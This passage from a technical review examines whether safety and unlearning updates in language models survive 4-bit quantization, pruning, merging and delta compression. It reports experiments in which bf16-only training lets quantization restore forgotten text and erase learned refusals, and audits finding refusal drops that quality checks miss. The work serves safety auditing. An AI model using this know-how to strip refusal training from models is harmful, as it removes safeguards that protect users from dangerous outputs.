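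If 10,000 weights are each raised by 0.0005 and then rounded with a step of 0.05, each has a 1% chance of crossing a rounding boundary. About 100 of them therefore jump by 0.05, and the other 9,900 round to the same values as they would have without the change. The total change before rounding is 10,000 × 0.0005 = 5, and the expected total after rounding is the same, 100 × 0.05 = 5.

The exact number of jumps is a matter of chance. The variance of the change in one weight is Δ|δ| − δ², or about 0.000025 here. For 10,000 independent weights the variances add up to about 0.25, and the square root of this is the standard deviation, 0.5. The total after rounding is therefore 5, give or take 0.5. In general, if d weights change by the same small amount and their effects add up, the ratio of the total change to its random variation is approximately:

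signal-to-noise ratio ≈ √(d|δ|/Δ)

This gives √100 = 10 in the example, which matches 5 divided by 0.5. The ratio grows with the number of changed weights, so a large model can preserve an update even if each change is a tiny fraction of a step.

In the unlearning runs discussed earlier, the typical change was between a sixtieth and a ninetieth of a step, so at most 1% to 2% of the weights should round to a new value. One output of a layer in such a model may depend on 4,096 weights. If each changed by an eightieth of a step, about 51 would round to a new value, and the signal-to-noise ratio would be about 7.

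That figure assumes an input for which all the changes push the output in the same direction. For an unrelated input, the changes mostly cancel, and the random variation from rounding is about nine times as large as their remaining effect. Rounding therefore preserves the update's effect on inputs where the changes add up, and adds small random effects on the others.

By the same calculation, an update can survive on average even when overlap, the share of weights that round to the same value before and after fine-tuning, is close to 100%. Mishra and Mehreen measured an average weight change of 0.0000297 in an unlearned Llama-2-7B, against a 4-bit step of 0.268. They found an overlap of 99.94% when each matrix had its own scale and 100.00% when the whole model shared one, and concluded that quantization had undone the unlearning. But with evenly spread weights, a change of that size would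 leave 99.99% of weights at the same value even though the update survived on average.

A step of 0.268 is also much wider than the 0.006 to 0.010 in Yuan and Yuan's 4-bit copies. The wider step comes from using one scale for a model whose largest weights are around 2. Most weights are far smaller, so rounding would leave them all at one or two values, which would ruin the model with or without unlearning.

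### When the average no longer holds

Yuan and Yuan treat the even spread of weights as a simplifying assumption. It does not have to hold exactly. For a quantizer whose scales stay fixed, they approximate the surviving share of the update, ρ, as:

ρ ≈ Σ gₖ · p(bₖ)

Here bₖ is a boundary between two intervals, gₖ is the distance between the allowed values on either side of it, and p is the density of the weights at that point, with weights that changed more counting for more. If the allowed values are evenly spaced, the sum approximates the area under the curve p with narrow strips. That area is one, so ρ is close to one whenever p is smooth over the width of a step, as it is for a bell curve that spans several steps.

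The approximation is far off if the changed weights lie close to zero, inside a single interval. Training with bf16 weights only can cause this. At a learning rate of 0.00001, the half-spacing rule of bf16 typically freezes every weight larger than about 0.0039, and smaller weights cannot grow past that value. If the interval around zero extends beyond 0.0039 on both sides, every weight that changed rounds to zero both before and after training. The largest weight in the group is frozen too, so the step stays the same. The quantized group is therefore identical before and after training, and ρ is exactly zero.

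Yuan and Yuan prove this for simple rounding. In one of the 4-bit formats they study, the interval around zero extends to a fifteenth of the group's largest weight, so the proof applies to groups whose largest weight is above about 0.059. Larger groups are more likely to contain such a weight, so formats with one scale for a whole row of a matrix are riskier than those with a scale for every 64 or 128 weights. In a one-billion-weight Llama model, 18% to 25% of these smaller groups met the condition.

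Training can also change the scale used to round a group of weights. If the largest weight in a group rises from 0.080 to 0.081, the 4-bit step rises from 0.01 to 0.010125, and a weight stored as five steps goes from 0.05 to 0.050625 even if training never changed it. One changed weight can therefore move a whole group, in a pattern that has little to do with the rest of the update. In Yuan and Yuan's measurements, shifts in scale accounted for no more than about 4% of the update's strength, so the effect seems minor in practice.

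GPTQ does not fit the calculation either, because it adds a weighted sum of earlier rounding errors to each weight before rounding it (*When Does Compensating Inherited Quantization Error Help?*, 2026). If one weight crosses a rounding boundary, its new error changes the values that GPTQ rounds next, including weights that fine-tuning left alone. The adjustment keeps the layer's output on the sample text close to that of the fine-tuned model. This should help to preserve the update for similar text, but the sample text may contain few or no harmful requests.

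### What sparsity and low rank mean for survival

The signal-to-noise ratio depends on d|δ|, the combined size of all the changes, so an update that changes fewer weights survives just as well if it changes each of them by proportionally more. The following table uses a step of 0.05.

| Weights changed | Change in each | Expected number of jumps | Total before rounding | Total after rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
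| 10,000 | 0.0005 | 100 | 5 | 5, give or take 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 0.005 | 100 | 5 | 5, give or take 0.47 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 100 | 5 | 5 |
| 100 | 0.0005 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.05, give or take 0.05 |

Sparsity is a problem only in the last row, where few weights change and the changes are also small. There is a 37% chance that none of the 100 weights crosses a boundary, in which case rounding erases the update completely. Updates that are sparse because training used only bf16 weights have a further weakness, because nearly all of their changes may lie in the interval around zero.

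Abitante and colleagues argue that low-rank updates survive quantization better. LoRA trains well at learning rates around 0.0001, compared with 0.00001 or less for full fine-tuning in unlearning, and it has a scaling factor that enlarges the update. Both make individual changes larger, so more of them move a weight across a rounding boundary. This argument depends on the size of the changes, so it would apply equally to a full-rank update with changes as large.

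Low rank gives an update a separate advantage because of the structure of the rounding error. *On the Spectral Flattening of Quantized Embeddings* (2026) models this error as random, with a mean of zero and a variance proportional to the square of the step, Δ. For evenly spread weights, the standard deviation is Δ/√12. In a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix with a step of 0.008, a rank-one update that changes every weight by 0.0001, up or down, has a Frobenius norm of 0.41. The rounding error has a Frobenius norm of about 9.5, which is 23 times as large.

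But the error is spread over thousands of patterns, while the update is concentrated in one. The largest singular value of a random matrix, which is the strength of its strongest pattern, is roughly the matrix's standard deviation times the sum of the square roots of its height and width. For the error, that is 0.0023 × (64 + 64), or about 0.30. The update's single pattern has a strength of 0.41, so it is stronger than any pattern in the error. If an update of the same overall size were spread equally over all 4,096 patterns, each would have a strength of only 0.006, too weak to distinguish from the error.

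Real updates fall between these extremes. Perin and colleagues found that six patterns per matrix were enough to make a model refuse plainly harmful requests, so the strength of a few patterns may matter more than the rank of the whole update. *Spectral Unforgetting* (2026) assumes that every fine-tuning update consists of a useful low-rank part and a remainder that resembles random noise. If this is right, rounding mostly adds to noise that the model already tolerates.

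The evidence from methods that compress updates is mixed. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (2026) cites BitDelta, which stores only the direction of each weight's change and one size for the whole matrix, with little loss. The exact size of each change apparently doesn't matter much, which is encouraging for rounding. However, the paper also cites Delta-CoMe, whose developers found that keeping only the strongest patterns harmed the model, so the weaker ones are not all noise.

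### Pruning

If training raised a weight from 0.023 to 0.024, pruning it removes the whole 0.024, which is 24 times the size of the change. The remaining weights keep their exact changes. Pruning a random half of the weights, and the same half in the starting model, leaves about half of the update.

Magnitude pruning can preserve more than this, because the program chooses the smallest weights afresh for each model. It acts like a quantizer with one wide interval around zero and no rounding elsewhere. Some weights that lay just below the cutoff c before fine-tuning lie just above it afterwards, so they go from zero in one pruned model to c in the other. These jumps make up for many of the changes lost inside the interval. If the changes are small and unrelated to the size of the weights, the surviving share is:

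ρ ≈ P(|w| > c) + 2c · p(c)

The first term is the share of weights that pruning keeps. The second comes from weights that cross the cutoff on either side of zero, and p(c) is the density of weights at the cutoff. For weights that follow a bell curve, ρ is 0.996 after pruning the smallest 20% and 0.93 after pruning half. After 20% pruning, Yuan and Yuan measured similar values, 0.996 and 1.014, for two training methods that preserve small changes. They measured zero for training that used bf16 alone and so changed almost only small weights.

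Pruning can do harm even when ρ is close to one, because ρ compares two models that have both lost the same kind of weights. Deleting half of the weights can damage a model's abilities, including its ability to recognise a harmful request, even if the average difference between the starting and fine-tuned models is almost intact.

### Averaging

An equal merge of two models halves both updates, and an equal merge of ten leaves a tenth of each. How much remains in the direction of the safety update also depends on the other model. If the first model has the safety update and a share λ of the merge, then:

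ρ = λ + (1 − λ) · ⟨ΔW₂, ΔW₁⟩ / ‖ΔW₁‖²

The second term is zero if the two updates are unrelated, positive if the other model has learned something similar, and negative if its training worked against refusal. Many people merge models that all began as the same safety-tuned chat model. Each of these models started with the full safety update, so their average keeps it except where later training weakened it.

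People often quantize a model after merging it. When merging halves the changes, it also halves the number of weights that cross a rounding boundary, so the signal-to-noise ratio falls by a factor of √2. In the example with 10,000 weights, it would drop from 10 to about 7. The merge itself therefore causes a much greater loss than the added rounding noise.

### Why the arithmetic does not settle behaviour

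Halving a safety update does not necessarily halve the refusals. Suppose a model's log-odds of refusing a request (the logarithm of the ratio between its chance of refusing and its chance of answering) rise in proportion to the strength of the update. If the full update raises them from −3 to 5, the chance of refusal goes from 5% to 99%. Half the update raises them to 1, which gives a 73% chance. If the full update had raised them to 13, half would have raised them to 5, which still gives 99%. Real models do not respond exactly in proportion, because each layer transforms the previous layer's output. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* cites work in which moving fine-tuned models part of the way back to their starting weights made them more robust, and other work in which going beyond the full update improved aligned models.

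Nor does a surviving update protect a model from the rounding error itself. The quantized weights are the starting weights plus the safety update plus an error for every weight in the model:

Q(W(after)) = W(before) + ΔW + E

In the rank-one example above, E was 23 times as large as ΔW. Most quantization methods try to keep E or its effects small, but they do not consider which part of the model it damages. Yu and colleagues illustrate this with a simple identity:

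‖(Q(W(after)) − W(before)) − ΔW‖² = ‖Q(W(after)) − W(after)‖²

The starting weights cancel when the error in the weight change is calculated, so minimising the squared error gives the same result whether or not the program is given the fine-tuning changes. Two sets of errors can be equally large even if one partly reverses the safety update and the other doesn't affect it.

Treating E as random noise helps estimate its size but can be misleading about its effects. Kaya found that shuffled copies of a real rounding error had almost no effect on refusal on average, whereas scaling the real error up or down changed refusal roughly in proportion. The effect therefore depends on the particular pattern of errors, which can't be predicted from the number of bits or the share of the update that survives.

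## Experiments that follow a known weight change through compression

Several groups have compressed models from before and after a known weight change, the comparison needed to distinguish erasure from disturbance. Most studied changes other than refusal, such as the loss of a memorised text or a favourite animal, because these are easy to measure. The more closely the training resembled safety fine-tuning, the more the results apply to refusal.

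### Forgotten text that returns at 4 bits

Zhang and colleagues used two collections from MUSE, a benchmark for unlearning: BBC news articles and the Harry Potter novels. For each collection, MUSE includes a 7-billion-weight model that memorised the texts and a second model trained without the part to be forgotten.

Zhang and colleagues tried two ways of removing the memorised text. Gradient ascent runs ordinary training in reverse, so each step makes the text less probable. Negative preference optimization (NPO) adapts DPO and treats the text as a reply to avoid. Because either method can ruin a model, they also ran each with a safeguard, either further training on related text the model should remember or a penalty for changing its predictions on that text. They used a learning rate of 0.00001, with ten passes through the news and five through the novels.

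With a safeguard, the models kept an average of 21% of the knowledge they were meant to forget when run in full precision. Round-to-nearest quantization to 4 bits raised this to 83%, while quantization to 8 bits changed their behavior little. The table shows one case, NPO with further training on the news articles. The scores, from 0 to 100, measure how closely the model's words match the correct ones.

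| Model | Precision | Recites forgotten articles | Answers questions about them | Answers questions about articles to keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | Full | 58.4 | 63.9 | 55.2 |
| Before unlearning | 4-bit | 34.2 | 54.4 | 48.2 |
| After unlearning | Full | 0.3 | 46.1 | 38.6 |
| After unlearning | 8-bit | 0.1 | 44.2 | 37.0 |
| After unlearning | 4-bit | 33.2 | 51.4 | 48.2 |

The two 4-bit models are almost indistinguishable, as expected if rounding erases the weight change. Unlearning had also damaged the model's knowledge of the articles it was meant to keep, and rounding repaired that damage too, which random disturbance would be unlikely to do.

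Recovery was less complete for the novels. At 4 bits, the starting model scored 85.3 for recitation, and three of the four models unlearned with a safeguard scored between 66.0 and 75.6. The fourth scored 17.9, so a good deal of its update must have survived. Gradient ascent without a safeguard seemed to withstand quantization perfectly only because it had destroyed the model, which also scored zero on everything it was supposed to keep.

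GPTQ and AWQ did not help. In the case shown in the table, the recitation score was 30.1 with GPTQ and 29.4 with AWQ. Zhang and colleagues point out that these methods use general sample text, which does not guide quantization toward preserving the forgetting.

The proposed remedy, SURE, makes the update larger. It raises the learning rate to 0.0001 and trains only the 1% to 10% of the model's parts with the strongest gradients on the text to be forgotten. On the novels, adding SURE to NPO with further training cut the 4-bit recitation score from 66.0 to zero, but the score on material the model should keep also fell, from 53.2 to 43.2. The benefit is more doubtful on the news articles, because the model trained with SURE had forgotten less before quantization, which left less forgetting to undo. Its recitation score was 23.4 before quantization and 21.1 afterwards, while the same method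 without SURE scored 0.3 before quantization.

SURE can also seriously damage a model. When combined with gradient ascent on the novels, it reduced a truthfulness score from 35.1 to 0.2 and a factual knowledge score from 6.7 to 0. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the method is very sensitive to its settings. A developer who raised the learning rate tenfold to protect refusal would have to check for similar damage.

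In another test, closer to refusal training, they fine-tuned a model to reply "I do not know the answer" to questions about famous people, then measured how much it still revealed.

| Test | Before training | After training | After training, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filling in blanks | 85.9 | 76.6 | 66.6 |
| Direct questions | 76.4 | 25.7 | 47.3 |
| Adversarial questions | 77.7 | 34.2 | 66.9 |

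Quantization undid nearly half of training's effect on direct questions and three quarters of its effect on adversarial ones. Training had barely changed the fill-in-the-blank score, and Zhang and colleagues attribute its later fall to a general loss of ability. Without the starting model's 4-bit scores, we can't tell whether quantization erased the learned refusal or disturbed it. The results do show that a learned refusal can weaken at 4 bits, and that it may weaken most on adversarial questions.

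### How the training program stored the weights

These results seem to contradict the expected-value argument, by which an update made of many small changes should survive rounding on average. Yuan and Yuan found much of the explanation in the training code. Of the seven public unlearning repositories they examined, five keep the weights only in bf16 when run on a single GPU. One of the five, which Zhang and colleagues used, left 82.9% of the weights unchanged. Another popular program, OpenUnlearning, left 88% to 95% unchanged. It keeps a 32-bit master copy when it runs on several GPUs, so two teams could use the same code and settings and get updates with very different chances of surviving rounding.

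Yuan and Yuan tested this explanation by changing only how the program rounds each new weight when writing it back to memory. Instead of rounding to the nearest bf16 value, they used stochastic rounding, which rounds up or down at random with probabilities that make the result correct on average. If a change is a tenth of the gap between two bf16 values, the weight moves to the next value one time in ten. Small changes can then add up over many steps without a master copy.

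They repeated the news experiment with NPO and further training, using three random seeds for each version. The table gives average recitation scores after ten passes. FP4 and NF4 are 4-bit formats with unevenly spaced values. The GPTQ copies used one scale per matrix row.

| Storage during training | Weights changed | Unquantized | FP4 | GPTQ | NF4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| bf16, rounding to nearest | 17.1% | 0.00 | 30.21 | 19.01 | 1.40 |
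| The same, with Adam's running averages in 32 bits | 17.1% | 0.00 | 28.92 | 21.86 | 1.56 |
| bf16, stochastic rounding | 92.0% | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.00 |
| 32-bit master copy | 87.5% after conversion to bf16 | 0.00 | 0.45 | 0.26 | 0.10 |

Stochastic rounding almost eliminated the recovered text. Storing Adam's running averages at higher precision made no difference, because the program still rounded away the changes when it wrote the weights.

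But ten passes had pushed all of these models well beyond ordinary forgetting, and the text might have stayed hidden only because they were so far from their starting point. Yuan and Yuan therefore repeated the comparison with models from earlier in training, which still recited some of the text. Converting these models to FP4 raised the score from 9.1 to 34.0 with ordinary bf16 rounding, from 10.8 to 12.8 with stochastic rounding, and from 12.7 to 14.8 with a master copy.

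The better-stored updates were also larger, which could have helped them survive. At this earlier stage, the update from the master copy was only 25% larger than the one from ordinary bf16 training, so size can hardly explain the whole difference, though it probably explains some of it. In another experiment with a smaller model, raising the learning rate by 40% cut the recovery in FP4 from 26 to 7 percentage points, although nearly all the changes were still in small weights.

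The result also holds for larger and newer models. In one test, Llama-3.1-8B was trained to forget facts about invented authors. After ordinary bf16 training, quantizing the model to FP4 raised the average probability it gave to the forgotten answers from 14% to 36%. After training with stochastic rounding, quantizing raised it only from 2.9% to 3.6%.

### Formats and group sizes that preserve more

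The amount of text that returns depends on how the 4-bit format treats weights near zero. In FP4, the smallest value above zero is about 0.5% of the group's largest weight, and the next is almost 17%. Any weight below about 9% of the largest therefore becomes zero or nearly zero. NF4 rounds only weights below about 4% to zero, so it preserves more of the small weights that bf16 training can still change.

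This is why the recovery in NF4 was slight after ten passes. It was larger in the models from earlier in training, whose recitation score rose from 9.1 to 14.4. When Yuan and Yuan halved the learning rate, which confines the changes to even smaller weights, the NF4 score after ten passes reached 38.4. A format's apparent safety in one training run may therefore not carry over to another.

With GPTQ, the recovery depended on how many weights shared a scale. Yuan and Yuan quantized the same partly unlearned models in several ways, with one training run for each kind of rounding:

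| Weights sharing a scale | bf16, rounding to nearest (9.1 unquantized) | bf16, stochastic rounding (9.6 unquantized) |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 7.8 | – |
| 128 | 11.2 | 8.7 |
| 256 | 11.0 | 9.3 |
| Whole row | 19.2 | 12.1 |

Using one scale per row recovered the most text, as the theory predicts, but smaller groups did not fully preserve the weight change. With 256 weights per scale, the model recited hardly more of the articles, but a statistical test for whether it had seen them gave a result much closer to the original model's.

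Group size may also explain a conflict between the two papers. After ten passes, Yuan and Yuan found recitation scores of no more than 0.21 with GPTQ and AWQ in groups of 128, while Zhang and colleagues had reported about 30. Zhang and colleagues don't state their group size, so they may have used a coarser setting.

Training with stochastic rounding does not fully prevent recovery under a very coarse quantizer. With plain rounding to 4 bits and one scale per row, models trained this way still scored 17.4 for recitation, compared with 24.6 for models trained in ordinary bf16. The remaining recovery here is more likely to come from the size of the rounding error than from lost updates.

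Zephyr-7B, which Yuan and Yuan trained to forget facts about hacking, was an exception in the opposite direction. Quantization restored none of those facts, even after ordinary bf16 training. About 80% of the weights in the trained layers were below 0.0039 in magnitude, so bf16 rounding kept relatively few of them from changing during training. The 4-bit steps in those layers were also narrow.

### Position matters more than sparsity

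Ordinary bf16 training makes an update sparse and confines it to small weights. To separate these effects, Yuan and Yuan trained a one-billion-weight Llama model entirely in 32 bits and allowed only 9.3% of its weights to change. These weights were close to zero in one version, randomly selected in another and large in a third. The table shows ρ, the surviving share of the update, and the average probability the model gave to the answers it was meant to forget.

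| Weights allowed to change | ρ in FP4 | Forgotten answers, unquantized | Forgotten answers, FP4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near zero | 0.18 | 13.8% | 40.0% |
| Random | 1.00 | 15.5% | 14.6% |
| Large | 1.02 | 16.7% | 15.2% |

All three updates were equally sparse and similar in size, but only the one near zero failed to survive. Pruning the smallest 20% of weights gave the same result. In a longer run, this pruning raised the probability of the forgotten answers by 39 percentage points for the update near zero and by less than one point for the other two.

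Many of the sparse updates from reinforcement learning and DPO may share part of this weakness. Even if training keeps a higher-precision master copy of the weights, converting the model to bf16 afterwards removes any total change smaller than half the gap between neighbouring bf16 values. That gap is narrower for small weights, so changes to them are more likely to survive the conversion, but these are also the weights that FP4 and pruning damage most.

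Yuan and Yuan suggest treating a model with caution if training changed no more than 40% of the weights it could have changed. This rule correctly predicted whether forgetting would weaken by at least five points in 62 of 67 unlearning runs. It was also right for all 23 runs in a more varied set, which included refusal training. All four preference-trained models in the earlier table of sparsity measurements fall below 40%, so they are worth testing. However, their training differed from the runs behind the rule, and their updates may well include enough larger weights to survive.

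### The same fault in refusal training

Yuan and Yuan also tested refusal directly. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on 400 unsafe requests paired with a standard refusal and 400 ordinary requests paired with helpful answers. They again used a learning rate of 0.00001, and trained for 150 steps with each of three random seeds. They then compressed the fine-tuned models and the starting model, and measured each one's refusal rate on 100 new unsafe requests. MXFP4 is another 4-bit format, in which 32 weights share a scale.

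| Model | Uncompressed | NF4 | MXFP4 | FP4 | Smallest 20% pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before refusal training | 6% | 22% | 10% | 20% | 13% |
| bf16, rounding to nearest | 99.0% | 96.7% | 85.7% | 48.3% | 12.3% |
| bf16, stochastic rounding | 99.3% | 99.7% | 99.0% | 99.7% | 99.3% |
| 32-bit master copy | 99.0% | 99.3% | 99.0% | 98.3% | 99.0% |

This is the clearest case of erasure in refusal training. After pruning, the model trained in bf16 alone refused 12.3% of the unsafe requests, about the same as the starting model's 13%, and ρ was practically zero. In FP4, about a quarter of the update survived, and the refusal rate was between those of the starting model and the uncompressed trained model. The other two training methods preserved almost all of the update and the refusal behavior.

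The training was much cruder than a developer's safety fine-tuning. Before compression, all three kinds of trained model also refused 93% to 98% of a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous. Yuan and Yuan therefore describe what was retained as a template rather than calibrated safety. They detected refusals by searching for stock phrases. This method is generally weak, but it worked here because the replies were so uniform. A manual check of 540 replies agreed with it 98.9% of the time.

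Whether the fault affects released chat models depends on the software that trained them. Standard mixed-precision training avoids it by keeping a 32-bit master copy of the weights. The risk is probably greater for people who fine-tune models on a single processor, where memory is short. Yuan and Yuan cite a November 2026 bug report that full fine-tuning in version 5 of Transformers, Hugging Face's widely used library, runs in bf16 alone without warning the user.

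### A preference that shifts although its update survives

Compression can preserve a weight update well without preserving the behaviour it produced. Masud and Shefa (2026) showed this in *Audit at the Precision You Deploy* using subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's output even though the output never mentions it. They told a copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to prefer pandas and had it continue 30,000 sequences of numbers. They then used LoRA to train two "student" copies of the same model on 7,500 of these continuations. They trained two control students the same way, on numbers from a copy that hadn't been told to prefer pandas.

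Masud and Shefa asked every student for its favourite animal in 50 different ways and measured the probability that the answer began with "panda". From this they subtracted the average probability for the two controls after the same compression, to remove any general effect of quantization on how often the model mentions pandas. They divided the difference by its value at 16 bits to get the strength of the preference, so a strength of one means no change.

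Masud and Shefa compared two 4-bit methods that don't use sample text, NF4 and HQQ. They used a group size of 64 for both and applied them to the same layers, leaving the output layer at 16 bits. The overall size of the rounding errors differed by only about 4%. Where the table gives two values, there is one for each student.

| Precision | Controls | Students trained on numbers | Relative strength | ρ |
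|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 17.3% | 53.1%, 55.8% | 1.00, 1.00 | 1 |
| HQQ, 4-bit | 16.9% | 60.9%, 66.9% | 1.23, 1.30 | 0.998 |
| NF4, 4-bit | 18.1% | 27.9%, 29.5% | 0.27, 0.30 | 0.994 |

NF4 left at least 99% of the update in its original direction, yet the students became much more like the controls in behaviour. This suggests that disturbance, rather than erasure of the update, weakened the preference. Comparing only the students' answers with those of the compressed starting model would not have revealed this. At 8 bits the preference hardly changed.

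To test which property of the errors mattered, Masud and Shefa shuffled all the HQQ errors, including those in the output layer, within each group of 64 weights, which kept the size of each error but moved it to a different weight. Four shuffles produced average strengths of about 1.0, 0.2, 1.6 and 0.7. In the two most extreme cases, the controls moved by less than two percentage points, so the errors affected the preference itself rather than the model's general liking for pandas. The average over the four shuffles is about 0.9, which suggests that the direction of the effect depends on how the errors are arranged and that most of the effect cancels out over many arrangements.

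Quantizing only the output layer isolates disturbance even more cleanly, because training never changed that layer and the whole update stays intact. At 3 bits, this still reduced the students' probability of answering "panda" from 53–56% to 41–42%, while the starting model stayed near 17%. A learned behaviour can therefore depend on weights that training did not change.

The model's activations were no better a guide to the panda probability. Masud and Shefa measured how training had shifted the activations in a middle layer, just before the model answered. Under 4-bit HQQ, the shift kept roughly 90% of its alignment and more than 93% of its strength. Random noise with the same overall size as the HQQ errors preserved the shift about as well, but lowered the panda probability in all three trials, by 1 to 22 percentage points.

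### Preferences taught openly

Developers teach refusal with explicit examples, so students that learned about pandas openly are a more relevant comparison. Masud and Shefa trained two more copies on replies that mentioned pandas, and stopped training when their preference matched that of the other students, at about 51%. The relative strength of this preference was 0.99 and 1.02 under 4-bit HQQ, and 1.04 and 0.98 under NF4. When they reversthe signs of the HQQ errors or shuffled them, it ranged from 0.64 to 1.02. The openly taught preference was therefore far steadier than the subliminal one, but it still lost more than a third of its strength in the worst case.

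Masud and Shefa acknowledge a confound in this comparison. The open training took only 9 steps to reach this level, against 342 for the number sequences, so the updates also differed in size. If size explains the results, the smaller update was the more stable one. Zhang and colleagues' remedy for unlearning relies on the opposite relationship. Both relationships could plausibly hold, because a larger update helps only against erasure, and almost nothing was erased here.

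Refusal also tends to start from a much higher probability than 55%, which gives it some protection. NF4 lowered the subliminal students' log-odds of answering "panda" by about 1.1, and the same shift would reduce a refusal rate of 99% only to about 97%. A disguised request that the model refuses about half of the time lacks this protection, so a shift like this might show up in responses to jailbreaks before it shows up in responses to plain requests.

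### Compressing only the update

Some methods leave the starting model at full precision and compress only the difference that fine-tuning made. A company that runs many fine-tuned versions of one model can then keep a single copy of the starting weights in memory and add a small file for each version. Liu, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *BitDelta*, reduced this difference to one bit per weight. For each matrix they stored the sign of every change and a single size α, initially the average absolute change:

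W(compressed) = W(before) + α · sign(ΔW)

They then adjusted the α values so that the model's outputs on 800 short samples of web text matched those of the original fine-tuned model. This took about ten minutes even for a 70-billion-weight model. The following table shows the results for Llama-2-7B and its chat version. The last two table rows are for versions that use the strongest row-times-column patterns of each update matrix instead of the signs.

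| Model | Truthfulness | Mathematics | Conversation (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.0 | 13.6 | – |
| Chat model | 45.3 | 22.7 | 6.56 |
| One bit per change, before adjustment | 41.1 | 18.3 | 6.31 |
| One bit per change, after adjustment | 45.0 | 20.2 | 6.47 |
| 16 strongest patterns | 42.4 | 5.1 | 4.99 |
| 128 strongest patterns | 43.3 | 11.8 | 5.85 |

Storing each weight change as one bit preserved most of what the chat model had gained. Keeping only the strongest patterns in the changes worked much worse, and even 128 of them left the model weaker at mathematics than the base model. By contrast, Perin and colleagues needed only six patterns per matrix to make a similar model refuse plainly harmful requests, so refusal may be an unusually simple part of the update.

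None of the benchmarks in the table includes harmful requests. The chat model's update includes its safety training, so the one-bit version may well have preserved that training too, but good scores on conversation or mathematics are not evidence that it did.

The one-bit update is a fairly rough copy of the original. If the changes follow a bell curve, ρ is 2/π, or about 0.64, before any adjustment of α. It is lower for a sparse update, because the one-bit version also shifts every unchanged weight by α. If only a quarter of the weights changed, ρ would be about 0.16. By this measure, BitDelta preserves much less of a typical update than NF4 did in Masud and Shefa's experiment, yet it did far less damage to what the model had learned.

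The methods differ in the error they add. BitDelta's error can't be larger than the update, and it is about 60% as large if the update's values follow a bell curve. Quantizing the whole model adds an error that depends on the size of the weights. In the earlier rank-one example, that error was 23 times as large as the update.

DARE, another method for compressing updates, randomly drops a share p of the changes and multiplies the rest by 1/(1 − p). If p is 90%, a change of 0.0001 has a 90% chance of becoming zero and a 10% chance of becoming 0.001, so its average is still 0.0001. Rounding has a very similar effect on a small update. In the earlier example, where each weight changed by an eightieth of a step, rounding acts much like DARE with p set to 98.75%.

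Quantizing a whole model therefore combines two operations, which a rearrangement of the earlier formulas makes explicit:

Q(W(after)) = Q(W(before)) + ΔQ

ΔQ is the thinned-out update, which resembles DARE's output. Q(W(before)) is the starting model with its own rounding errors. BitDelta and DARE leave the starting model's weights unchanged, so the layers that detect a harmful request and turn that signal into a reply keep the precision they had during safety fine-tuning.

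## Refusal tests of quantized models

Most researchers who test the safety of quantized models send the same harmful requests to a chat model and its quantized copy, then compare how often each refuses, without examining the weights. These tests measure the behavior users would encounter. But they generally leave out the model from before safety fine-tuning, so they can't show whether a drop in refusals comes from quantization erasing the fine-tuning or disturbing the model in some other way.

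Early audits reached different conclusions. *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability* (Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2025) reviews six studies from 2024. One found no clear link between quantization and robustness to adversarial inputs. Another found that quantized copies of Vicuna 13B resisted complex jailbreaks better, and a third found that extreme quantization harmed protected groups in unpredictable ways. *Jagged Robustness* (Agnihotri, Xu and Vath, 2026) credits *Decoding Compressed Trust* (Hong and colleagues, 2024) with showing that compression affects some areas of alignment more than others.

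### Results of four audits

Later audits cover more models and formats but still disagree. Kadadekar tested 51 combinations of model and format, drawn from six models and from AWQ, GPTQ and a range of GGUF formats. In *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*, Prasad and Pal (2026) tested nine models at three precisions and six temperatures (temperature controls how randomly a model picks its words). Kharinaev and colleagues applied four quantization methods to two models, and Agnihotri and colleagues tested two small Qwen3 models.

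QUIK rounds most weights but leaves the most important ones unrounded. QuIP# and AQLM replace groups of weights with entries from a shared list of patterns, which lets them store weights in as few as 2 bits each. Agnihotri and colleagues use "INT4" to mean plain rounding.

| Audit | Models | Formats | Prompts | Scoring | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kadadekar | Six, with 1 to 8 billion weights | Q4_K_M | 220 harmful requests, 120 of them jailbreaks | Judge | Refusal rate within 3 points of the baseline |
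| Kadadekar | The same six | AWQ and GPTQ, 4-bit | The same 220 | Keywords | Refusal rate down 12 to 68 points |
| Kharinaev and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B | AWQ, QUIK and QuIP#, 4-bit | 1,067 safety questions | Judge | Safe replies between 0.2 points up and 8.6 down |
| Kharinaev and colleagues | The same two | QuIP# and AQLM, 2-bit | The same 1,067 | Judge | Safe replies down 4.0 to 14.7 points |
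| Prasad and Pal | Nine, from six families | AWQ, 4-bit | About 2,000 replies per setting | Six judges | Attack success rate no higher in seven models, up 17.5 points in one |
| Agnihotri and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | AWQ and INT4 | 300 unsafe requests | Judge | Requests fulfilled down 3.7 points with AWQ, up 4.3 with INT4 |
| Agnihotri and colleagues | Qwen3-1.7B | AWQ and INT4 | 450 unsafe requests | Judge | Requests fulfilled up 3.6 points with AWQ, up 20.9 with INT4 |

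4-bit rounding does not seem to have removed the safety updates from most of these models. Removing them should have made nearly every model much more willing to fulfil harmful requests, but most changed by a few points, up or down. The main exceptions, Kadadekar's AWQ and GPTQ copies and the smaller Qwen3 model, need a closer look.

### The losses under AWQ and GPTQ

Kadadekar tested whether someone who checked only the quality of a quantized model's writing would notice that it had stopped refusing. Kadadekar calls a quantized copy a "hidden danger" if its text quality improves or stays within 2 points of the baseline while its refusal rate falls by at least 10 points. Nine copies met this definition, and a tenth missed it only because its quality fell by 2.1 points. The nine included seven of the 11 AWQ and GPTQ copies tested. The refusal rates of the other four, all Qwen models, also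 fell by 14 to 48 points, but their text quality fell too, so an ordinary quality check might have caught them.

These refusal figures come from keyword matching. *Technical Report 134 v3* (2026), from Kadadekar's research project Banterhearts, also gives a judge's figures for the same replies, which are less dramatic. The table shows the report's figures for four models, with the keyword refusal rate first in each cell and the judge's rate second.

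| Model | Unquantized | Q4_K_M | AWQ | GPTQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
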